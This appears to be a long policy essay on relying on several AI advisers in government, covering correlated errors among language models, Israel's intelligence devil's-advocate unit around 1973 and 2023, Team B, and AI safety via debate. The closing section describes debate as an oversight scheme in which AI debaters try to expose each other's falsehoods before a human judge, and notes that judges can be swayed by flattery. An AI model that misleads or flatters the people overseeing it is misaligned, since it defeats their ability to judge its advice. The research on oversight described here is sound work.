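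An effective number of 1.41 sounds as if the second and third models were hardly worth asking. But the formula describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a vote will be. It also does not measure how often disagreement exposes a mistake. For two-option questions, if two advisers are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second will disagree with this share of the first one's mistakes:

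(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, roughly as in Hossain and colleagues' test, a second leading model would catch 40% of the first model's mistakes. It would catch 92% if their errors were independent, so it is a much worse check than its accuracy suggests. Catching 40% is still valuable when mistakes have serious consequences, and the second model would raise few false alarms, since it would disagree with a correct answer on only about 3% of questions.

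Correlations between pairs of advisers also don't show how often all the advisers fail together. Suppose three advisers are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and any two of them are both wrong on 2. If those 2 questions are the same for every pair, all three advisers are wrong together on 2 questions. If they are different for each pair, all three are never wrong on the same question, even though the pairwise correlations are the same as in the first case.

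In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly measured how often every model fails on the same question. On 330 open-ended mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Chen also tested models on two versions of the same 79 graduate-level science questions. When the models chose from a list of options, there was no sign of questions that all of them missed. When they had to write their own answers, they all got 10 questions wrong (12.7%). Ministers rarely get to choose from a list that contains the right answer, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every adviser will miss it. Both percentages are rough estimates because they rest on so few failures.

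### Similar models or hard questions?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that findings of this kind depend on two choices by the researcher. The objection comes from inside the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan helped formalise algorithmic monoculture.

To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to choose a baseline for how much agreement to expect from independent models. Kim and colleagues assumed that an independent model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong answer. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some questions are harder. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a model that allows for the difficulty of each question. The excess correlation shrank sharply on Helm, becoming slightly negative for some pairs, while some of it remained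 on Hugging Face. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

The other choice is which models to include. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, because a question that all of these models got wrong counted as hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which answered such questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models began to reappear. Correcting for difficulty can therefore hide a monoculture if all the models in the data belong to it. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this happened on Helm, where, by their account, all the models are proprietary. They recommend testing several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models.

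The objection matters less to someone relying on advice. If two advisers give a minister the same wrong answer about a dam, the minister is equally misinformed whether the cause is a hard question or similar training. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that varying difficulty makes even isolated teams fail together. But the remedy depends on the cause. A different kind of model may help if similar training is to blame, but if the question is hard, another model will not help much and the money is better spent on new measurements or a specialist. Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by adjusting for how hard the small models found each question. The correlation between leading models barely changed, so difficulty for small models, at least, does not explain the errors that leading models share.

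*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which Gorecki and Hardt presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested for monoculture and for the opposite worry, multiplicity. Under multiplicity, equally accurate models give different verdicts on the same person, so the outcome depends on which model an office uses. Gorecki and Hardt ran 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person and left no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model.

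Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates any sensible recruiter would reject, so not all of the gap is necessarily unfair.

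*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether exclusion of this sort does much harm. It considers who gets a job, not who gets an interview, and suggests that even the greatest possible correlation between firms' decisions may be fairly benign. Kim and colleagues report an earlier argument by Peng and Garg that about as many people are hired under monoculture, and that those who receive offers have more choice. This defence does not apply to public advice. A firm that overlooks one good applicant usually hires somebody else, who gains what the first applicant lost. If every regulator receives the same wrong estimate of banks' losses, no comparable gain offsets the harm.

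### Can advisers share standards without sharing errors?

Goldhaber hopes that AI advice would help rivals hold back together, which is a reason to want advisers to be more alike. Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In the first, almost everyone has a trusted adviser that points out that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Once everyone knows that others are hearing the same thing, a large majority comes to support halting the race. In the second, governments are tempted to sabotage one another's AI systems to stop any rival gaining a decisive lead. Advisers with a common understanding of the situation explain to each government where its moves would lead and which technical and institutional checks would let the rivals verify an agreement. If advisers reasoned in incompatible ways, each government could dismiss the other's warnings as propaganda.

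Goldhaber mentions that good reasoning might produce shared reasoning by itself, citing Aumann's agreement theorem. According to the theorem, two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs must reach the same probability for an event once their estimates are common knowledge between them. Real advisers are not perfectly rational, so Goldhaber makes shared standards a separate condition.

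Rival governments have a stronger basis for coordination when their AI advisers make independent mistakes, because a warning that both receive is better evidence of a real danger. Suppose two governments each consult an adviser that warns of a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, both governments receive a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% where it is not, so a joint warning is nine times as likely when the danger is real. If their mistakes are independent, the figures are 81% and 1%, so a joint warning is 81 times as likely. The drawback is that independent advisers jointly warn of a real danger slightly less often.

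The drawback of independent advisers is that they can disagree. In 18% of the cases where the danger is real, only one of the two governments receives a warning, and each may prefer the advice that suits it. Shared standards are most useful when the advisers disagree. If both set out their sources, assumptions, calculations and degree of confidence in the same form, experts from the two sides can find the point at which the advisers diverge and investigate it.

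There is some evidence that using the same method does not always lead models to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with the same form of reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is a weak test, because the models were small and the technique is not a standard of reasoning.

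Standards that set the content of an answer are riskier, because they give every adviser the same source of error. Examples are a rule that official statistics outrank other evidence and a shared table of how often coups or bank failures occur. If rivals want to share rules or data like these, at least one adviser should work without them.

Discussion between advisers can also destroy their independence. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of the same model see one another's estimates and revise their own twice. In teams of five, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but the copies' shared error did not change. Someone who saw only the final round would have mistaken the agreement for confirmation. The researchers could draw no conclusion about teams of different models because a software fault had shown some of them the wrong figures. A simple precaution is to record each adviser's answer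 before it sees the others' and give the decision-maker both the original and revised answers.

### Choosing models that fail on different questions

Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how independent their answers are. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Using models from different companies still protects against an outage or tampering at one company, though less than it seems if the models all depend on the same hardware. prue notes that most leading models run on Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in those chips or a break in their supply could disable several models at once.

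A better method is to test candidates on questions from the agency's own work whose answers are now known. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that the best team consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. This can fail if the errors are correlated. In one of their examples, teams of four models had to say whether a statement about transport within nerve cells was true. In a team of strong GPT models with an average accuracy of 81%, most made the same mistake. A mixed team averaging 72% got it right by three votes to one.

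Their procedure starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the truth, then repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most information beyond what the chosen models already provide. A model that nearly always gives the same answers as the others adds little, however accurate it is. Groups chosen this way did better than groups of the most accurate models on medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, though the models were mostly from the GPT-4o era.

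Using different models does not make up for using less accurate ones. Chen formed all 455 possible teams of three from 15 models and compared each team's majority vote with its best member. On average the vote did worse, by 10 percentage points on a harder set of questions and 2 points on an easier one, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of a single model, but the mixture did not beat the team made up of copies of the best model. Across their five-model mixtures, the members' accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between members hardly mattered.

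A weaker model can still help by flagging possible errors, as long as its answer doesn't count as a vote. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. Based on their average figures, a small model would disagree with roughly 55% of a leading model's mistakes, while another leading model would disagree with 40%. But the small model would also disagree with a correct answer on about 30% of all questions. That many false alarms may be acceptable for decisions to evacuate a city, which are rare and can be checked at length, but would overwhelm an office that handles thousands of benefit claims.

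Many policy questions have no known answers to test models against. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to compare models by the structure of their ordinary writing. They compress two models' answers separately and then together, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. If the combined file is hardly larger than one of the separately compressed files, the answers share much of their structure. A further step removes the effect of how often each model uses each character.

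Across 38 models, pairs whose writing differed more in structure made the same mistakes less often on ten unrelated tests. The excess of shared mistakes was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict how often pairs shared mistakes, so two advisers that express different opinions in conversation may still make the same mistakes. The link with structure was modest (rank correlation −0.22), so comparing structure is better suited to shortlisting advisers than to certifying that two are independent.

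Whichever method an agency uses, it needs to repeat the test when a supplier replaces a model, because the new version may be both more accurate and more like the other advisers.

### What the extra advice costs

Querying several models is cheap. Chen's reported experiments, with up to 67 models, cost about $270 in total. The larger expense is staff time for people who can resolve disagreements. If an agency pays for three models but employs nobody with the knowledge or authority to investigate when the models' answers conflict, officials will probably follow the majority or the model they already prefer.

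Conflicting advice also makes it easier for officials to pick the answer they want. Suppose each adviser has a 10% chance of endorsing a bad project. If three advisers always make the same mistakes, an official who wants the project approved has a 10% chance of finding support. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one endorses it is 27%. Independence thus helps an honest official notice mistakes but gives a dishonest one more chances to find support for a bad project. An official can do something similar by asking the same model again with different wording. An agency can limit this by choosing the advisers and the question in advance, keeping every answer, and showing all of them to whoever reviews the decision.

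False confidence is harder to prevent, because it arises when everything seems to be going well. In the example of two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time, about 5% of the answers they agree on would still be wrong. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect less than 1%. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem when they used ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, to decide which of two systems gave better answers. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant under a test that counted every vote as separate evidence, but not under one that allowed for shared errors.

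Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign. Disagreement is a warning too, so a decision-maker who took this advice literally would find no result reassuring. In the Colombian test, unanimous answers were also the most reliable. The advice makes more sense if it depends on the question. Agreement about an established point of law is good evidence, because errors there are rare and past cases can confirm the answer. But when models agree about whether an unfamiliar virus will spread, the reason may only be that they all learned from the same few papers. For such questions, the institute suggests adding different kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules. A laboratory result or an inspection can supply information that none of the models had.

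## An official devil's advocate: the Israeli intelligence unit set up after 1973

For about fifty years, Israeli military intelligence has had a small department whose staff are employed to argue against their colleagues' assessments. A government could set up a similar body to challenge an AI adviser, and the department's history gives some idea of where such a body would help and where it would fail.

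On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught it largely unprepared. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that the army's Military Intelligence Directorate (Aman) had received ample warning and explained it away. Aman did so because of a belief that Israelis call "the conception" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). It was sure that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to support an invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But President Anwar Sadat of Egypt wanted a war damaging enough to force Israel to negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula, and he did not need to defeat Israel to achieve that.

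American intelligence analysts made the same mistake. In their joint watch report of 4 October they still judged a major war unlikely, and in a CIA bulletin on the day of the attack they wrote that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reprints both. A second agency with its own staff therefore did not catch the error, much as a second AI model often repeats the first one's mistake.

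Aman set up its department on the commission's recommendation. Its formal name means Department of Control, but people usually call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for "on the contrary". Its slogan, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, was "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action". Israel also gave its other intelligence agencies, the Mossad and Shin Bet, a larger role in analysis, so that Aman would not be the only agency assessing the most important questions.

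### A critic inside the organisation

The department belongs to Aman but is separate from the research division, which writes the assessments. A 2023 history by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, which Kobi Michael reviews in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, describes how the department can argue the opposite case, produce a shadow assessment, develop alternatives or peer-review a paper.

The assessments the unit challenges are often too vague to attack, or mix several arguments together. The critics may not know everything the analysts have said and done, which makes their objections easy to dismiss. Constant confrontation also damages relations with the people whose work they need to see. Similar efforts at the Mossad and Shin Bet had little success.

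The history also found that the department is most effective when its head has the trust of Aman's chief. This is a serious weakness. The chief in 1973, Eli Zeira, forcefully advocated the mistaken view, so a critic who depended on his trust would have had the least influence when it was most needed.

By 2023 the department had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to an Israeli press report that Hanauer and Connell cite. It still had access to top leaders, and its head used that access.

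### September and October 2023

Aman's new conception was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was deterred from fighting and could not mount a large attack. Some evidence supported this. Hamas had stayed out of the fighting between Israel and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and Gaza's economy was benefiting from calm.

The department's head disputed this view four times in a week. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12, he sent written notes to decision-makers throughout the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case in a speech at an annual intelligence assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before Aman's chief the next day. He said that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because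 it saw the strategic situation changing, as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, showed signs of recovery.

On 7 October, ten days after the last of these warnings, Hamas invaded southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

The details of the four warnings come from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, when everyone knew he had been right. Hanauer and Connell rely on the same press coverage, so their report does not independently confirm his account. A long article in The Jerusalem Post on the army's investigation of its intelligence work calls the department "small and almost powerless" but does not mention the warnings. The letter names meetings and says the notes circulated widely, so a false account would be easy to expose, but this is still one participant's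 version.

The inquiries give firmer evidence of the wider failure. Aman obtained a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, "Jericho Wall", in spring 2022, but its officers dismissed it as unrealistic. The army later learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. A panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that the available intelligence could and should have led to an alert, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

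The army's first investigations did not cover how it had handled intelligence about Hamas's attack plans since 2018, so its chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine this, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. In July 2026 Numa blamed reliance on technology for the failure, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The army ran all these inquiries itself, but Herzi Halevi, who commanded it at the time of the attack, has called for a state commission, as The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* reports.

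### Why the warnings changed nothing

The department's head had access to senior officials but, as far as the published account shows, no evidence of his own. His argument was about diplomacy and Palestinian politics. It didn't give the date, place or method of an attack, so even an officer who believed it would not have known what to do on any given day. According to the headline of one Israeli article, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", a much smaller threat than an invasion by thousands of fighters.

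The army was already preparing for a limited raid. Around 24 and 25 September, officers in its Southern Command thought one so likely that they proposed striking first. Their superiors refused but sent more infantry to the border and alerted the air force, according to *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article on the politics of the surprise.

Other people had the evidence that the department's head lacked. On 19 September, two days before his first note, intelligence staff in the army's Gaza Division circulated a report on Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking. Border lookouts had reported drills for months. A non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, whom the press calls V., had noticed that the exercises matched the captured plan. But V. and the lookouts were junior and had to report through superiors who did not believe them. V.'s superior in the Gaza Division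 either did not pass the warnings to Aman's chief or passed on a vague version on 3 October. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reported that in September 2026 the army dismissed the division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary".

The department's head could explain why Hamas might attack and V. could show how, so together they might have made a much stronger case. The department had been set up to keep senior officers from ignoring dissent, but nobody had connected it to the junior staff who were dissenting.

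The unit also had few allies among the analysts. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that in 1973 many people inside Aman warned of war and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. When nearly all the staff disagree with the official sceptic, a chief can easily conclude that the sceptic is objecting only because the job requires it.

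Earlier alarms made it worse. V. had been warning of an invasion since 2022. When Aman itself warned of possible danger in April 2023 and nothing happened, officers treated the episode as a false alarm and a waste of resources. They learned only during the war that Hamas had nearly attacked that April. A warning can look false because the adversary changed its mind, so one that does not come true is only weak evidence against the person who gave it.

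As far as the published account shows, nobody had to answer the department's notes. In the early hours of 7 October, a few hours before Hamas attacked, Israeli agencies had noticed unusual activity in Gaza, and Halevi asked Aman to re-examine its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. According to Hanauer and Connell, this was the first known request from a senior commander for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza.

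Arguably, a better department would have made no difference. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff could have persuaded leaders who did not want to be persuaded. *Bringing Politics Back In* goes further and argues that no organisational change can remedy the political causes of surprise. In summer 2023 two intelligence chiefs warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness, but he discounted the warning because it conflicted with his priorities. The belief that Hamas was deterred suited his coalition, so he had no reason to question it. An unofficial civilian commission also alleged that he had received repeated warnings (The Times of Israel, *'Arrogance and inherent blindness'*, 2024).

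This is persuasive about policy towards Gaza, but less so about readiness at the border. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that one hour's warning would have let him put the villages' security squads on alert and get his soldiers equipped and in position. Nobody had to give up the belief that Hamas was deterred to issue that warning; they only had to think it might be wrong that week. Leaders are more likely to listen to a critic who asks for a small precaution than to one who asks them to admit that their policy has failed.

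The army has decided to have Moshe Schneid, a reserve brigadier general, expand the department to the size of a brigade. It will second-guess nearly all the work of Aman's analysts and of the signals unit. But the army's investigators did not regard this as a major solution, and put more weight on hiring people with broader academic training and keeping specialists in post for longer. A larger department also doesn't make it safer for a lookout to speak. In August 2026 the October Council, a group of survivors and bereaved families, said that personnel still feared raising warnings, according to Gordon and Rubinstein (2026), in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*.

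### Team B, a challenge that was heard

The CIA's director, William Colby, also wanted a devil's advocate after 1973. His staff tried one at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and then spent most of the year interviewing intelligence managers about a permanent version. Most opposed it. Some said that a person playing a role drifts into extreme positions because everyone knows it is a role. Others pointed to tight deadlines, or asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that the agency itself did not believe. The study also observed that managers preferred the proposals that were least likely to have any effect.

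Under a compromise in February 1975, a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the compromise.

The better-known American experiment began outside the agencies, when a board of presidential advisers on intelligence asked in 1975 for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put it off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. Three outside panels, each called Team B, examined the same questions as the government's analysts. The panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked with the analysts quietly and, in Marchio's judgement, constructively. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader subject of Soviet objectives. Marchio calls its report a lengthy polemic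 intended to discredit the analysts. The report soon leaked, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, used it in their campaign.

Several of the panel's claims turned out to be exaggerated. Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, points out that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. Aman had explained away the signs of war, and Team B treated missing evidence as a sign of a threat, so almost no observation could have counted against either group's theory.

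Pipes defended the panel in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986). He argued that its task was to work out what Soviet leaders intended, and that counting weapons could not show this. In his view, CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. The criticism is fair, and Aman had made much the same mistake when it assumed that Sadat would fight only a war he could win. But a sound objection to the analysts' method doesn't justify the bomber forecast or show that the panel's own conclusions were right.

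The choice of members also limited what anyone could learn from the exercise. The organisers deliberately picked experts who already took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did. Such a panel would probably have reached a dark conclusion whether or not the threat was greater, so its conclusion gave the president little information. The panel's arguments could still be useful, but only to someone with the time and knowledge to check them one by one.

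A critic's influence evidently depends on political support as well as on the quality of the argument. Israel's department was right in 2023 but had almost no influence, while Pipes's panel was influential despite being wrong on important points. An institution needs some way to judge a critic's argument separately from the political support behind it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The complaint that a devil's advocate is only playing a part has some experimental support. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a dissenter who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of assigned advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the assigned advocates did, even when the others knew that the advocate agreed with the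 assigned position. The assignment itself therefore seems to weaken the effect.

Assigned criticism can still be better than none. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of earlier experiments, mostly laboratory exercises. In the basic comparison, some participants received only an expert's recommendation, while others also received a critique of its assumptions. Those who saw the critique made better decisions on the whole.

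The two findings are compatible because Schwenk compared appointed devil's advocates with no criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared them with sincere critics. An institution should first make sure that any sincere dissenters are heard, and appoint someone to dissent if it has none. Both findings are limited evidence about a permanent office, because participants in a laboratory do not have to work with the critic for years or remember the critic's earlier false alarms.

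The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* proposes training all analysts to challenge assumptions instead of relying on a few designated contrarians. It also suggests a channel like the US State Department's, through which junior staff can send dissenting views to senior leaders without fear of retaliation. Sternberg and colleagues reply, in effect, that a culture of criticism needs an institution to sustain it. V.'s case suggests combining the two approaches by giving junior staff a protected channel to a critic who has access to senior leaders.

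### A body that challenges an AI adviser

A ministry that relies on an AI adviser could give a few people the job of disputing the AI's advice. AI systems can argue an assigned side too, but a human team can telephone a port manager or visit a dam.

The challengers need separate information because, if they read only the adviser's summary and its sources, they can find faults in its reasoning but not a false figure in the data. They need their own budget for inspections and outside experts, and a way for junior staff to reach them directly. A clerk who notices that the adviser's figures do not match the files in a local office is in V.'s position. The challengers also need technical skill. Alexander Claver, who holds the post of devil's advocate in Dutch military intelligence, says in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* that the role's long-term value depends on learning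 to review complex, data-driven systems. Sternberg and colleagues worry that their own department is falling behind in this skill while the people it works with trust automation more and more.

The people who chose or run the AI adviser have a reason to defend it, so the body should report directly to the minister or the board. The technology office should have no say over the body's budget or who leads it. Outside reviewers of AI companies face a similar difficulty when a company controls what they see.

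The events of 2023 show that access is not enough. The decision-maker should also have to answer a serious objection in writing before acting, or soon afterwards in an emergency. To be useful, the answer needs to cover which part of the objection is wrong, what evidence would change the decision, and whether a small precaution is worth taking in the meantime. A named official should write it, because if the minister's staff ask the AI adviser for a draft, the reply will come from the same system whose advice is being challenged.

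The body should also keep a record of its objections, including the false alarms. Sternberg and colleagues argue that success means encouraging competition between interpretations, not being right. That standard is reasonable for a single objection, since a wrong one can still expose a weak assumption, but if it were the only standard for the whole office, failure would be almost impossible to detect. Each objection should state what the body expects to happen, by when, and with what probability. The record should stay open to correction, because the apparent false alarm of April 2023 looked quite different after the army captured Hamas's documents.

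Even a competent devil's advocate can raise more false alarms than good warnings. Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are seriously wrong. If the devil's advocate catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones, it will raise 59 objections, of which only 10 are right. A minister who finds that about five out of six objections are mistaken may stop reading them, even though the devil's advocate catches 10 serious mistakes a year.

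Limiting the body to the most important decisions, as proposed in the American compromise of 1975, reduces this problem. If it reviews only the 100 most consequential recommendations, and 10 of these are wrong because they concern harder questions, the same error rates give about 5 correct objections and 4 or 5 false ones. The minister then has good reason to read each objection, but nobody looks for the 10 mistakes among the other 900 recommendations. Aman instead plans to review nearly everything, so the enlarged department will need to rank its objections if senior officers are to notice the ones that matter.

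The more visible drawbacks are staffing and delay. Most ministries could not staff a large team of critics, and even a small one needs people the ministry would like to use elsewhere. Waiting two days for a written answer may do little harm when planning a port but a great deal during an epidemic. Ministries could set a shorter deadline for emergencies, or let a decision go ahead provided someone reviews it within a week.

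Dissent can also become a ritual. If the body objects to everything, its objections don't help the minister tell wrong advice from right. The body should be free to report that it found no fault. Ritual dissent can even do harm by encouraging officials to shirk, as Sagan described guards doing. The American study of 1974 warned that managers might accept only a harmless form of dissent. A sensible test for a ministry is whether its challengers have ever changed a decision. If they have changed none in several years, either the AI adviser is remarkably good or nobody is listening to the challengers, and the record of objections should help to show which.

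## Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides before a human judge

A ministry that cannot spare staff for a team of human critics could have a second AI system argue against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, taking turns to make short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side wins exactly what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

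The judge may know much less than the debaters. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and the opponent only has to find one weak point. Irving and colleagues wanted to use the judge's verdicts to train AI systems. An institution could also hold debates between systems that are already trained. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI.

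A debate can settle a question that is too big for the judge to work through alone. Suppose one debater claims that a certain position in a board game is winning. If players have 30 possible moves at each of the next ten turns, the game could go about 590 trillion ways, far too many for the judge to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply it rates as strongest, the first debater answers, and they continue this way, so the judge follows only one game to the end.

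Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a proof short enough to verify. The same judge can handle problems in the class PSPACE by judging a debate, provided the debaters play perfectly, which real debaters do not. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes many questions about who wins a game.

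Language models were too weak in 2018 to debate in words, so the first test used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing pixels, one at a time, to the judge, a simple image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier identified the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. This was an easier test than one with a human judge, who may already have an opinion and can be swayed by flattery.

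### A debate about a bypass

Suppose a transport minister asks whether a bypass would relieve a congested town. The first adviser says it would, because 40% of the vehicles in the town centre are only passing through. The second replies that surveyors counted them in August, when tourists drive to the coast. The first answers that a November count gave nearly the same figure. The second points out that the November count covered only the coast road, and that an appendix to the same report gives 12% for the town as a whole.

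The minister cannot build a traffic model but can check whether the figure in the appendix is 12%. If it is, the first adviser loses its main argument; otherwise the second does. With only one adviser, the minister would have heard about the 40% but probably not about August.

The debate worked because the appendix existed and one of the advisers had read it. Otherwise the minister would have had to choose between two plausible stories. The debate leaves open whether relieving the town is worth the money. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly objected that the experiments on debate use questions with clearly right and wrong answers, which many real questions don't have.

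### Sixty-eight judges and 121 claims about COVID-19

Early results with language models were mixed. In a 2022 experiment described by Quanta Magazine, people who read AI-written arguments for different answers did no better on a hard multiple-choice test than people who had no help. In 2024 a group at Anthropic had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read, and AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that when the debaters have no such private information, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers the question without one.

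*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked all 121 claims against scientific papers.

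In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false". Both could cite sources, and the judge could question either. For comparison, the judges also held sessions with a single copy of GPT-4o that argued for one answer, which researchers call consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes. The judges gave an answer before and after each session.

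| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, so the gap between debate and a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges. They were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after a session with one adviser. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of their sessions with one adviser and in 8.6% of their debates.

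Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone with no information who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing the single adviser.

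### Comparing debate with a good adviser

Rahman and colleagues had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This matches a debate, in which one of the two sides is always wrong, but a ministry would not keep an adviser that argued for the wrong answer that often.

Their detailed results allow a rough estimate of how a better adviser would do. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right in a share q of cases, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

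84% × q + 37% × (1 − q).

Judges were right 70% of the time with debate. They would do equally well with a single adviser that is right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, so replacing it with a debate would make them less accurate.

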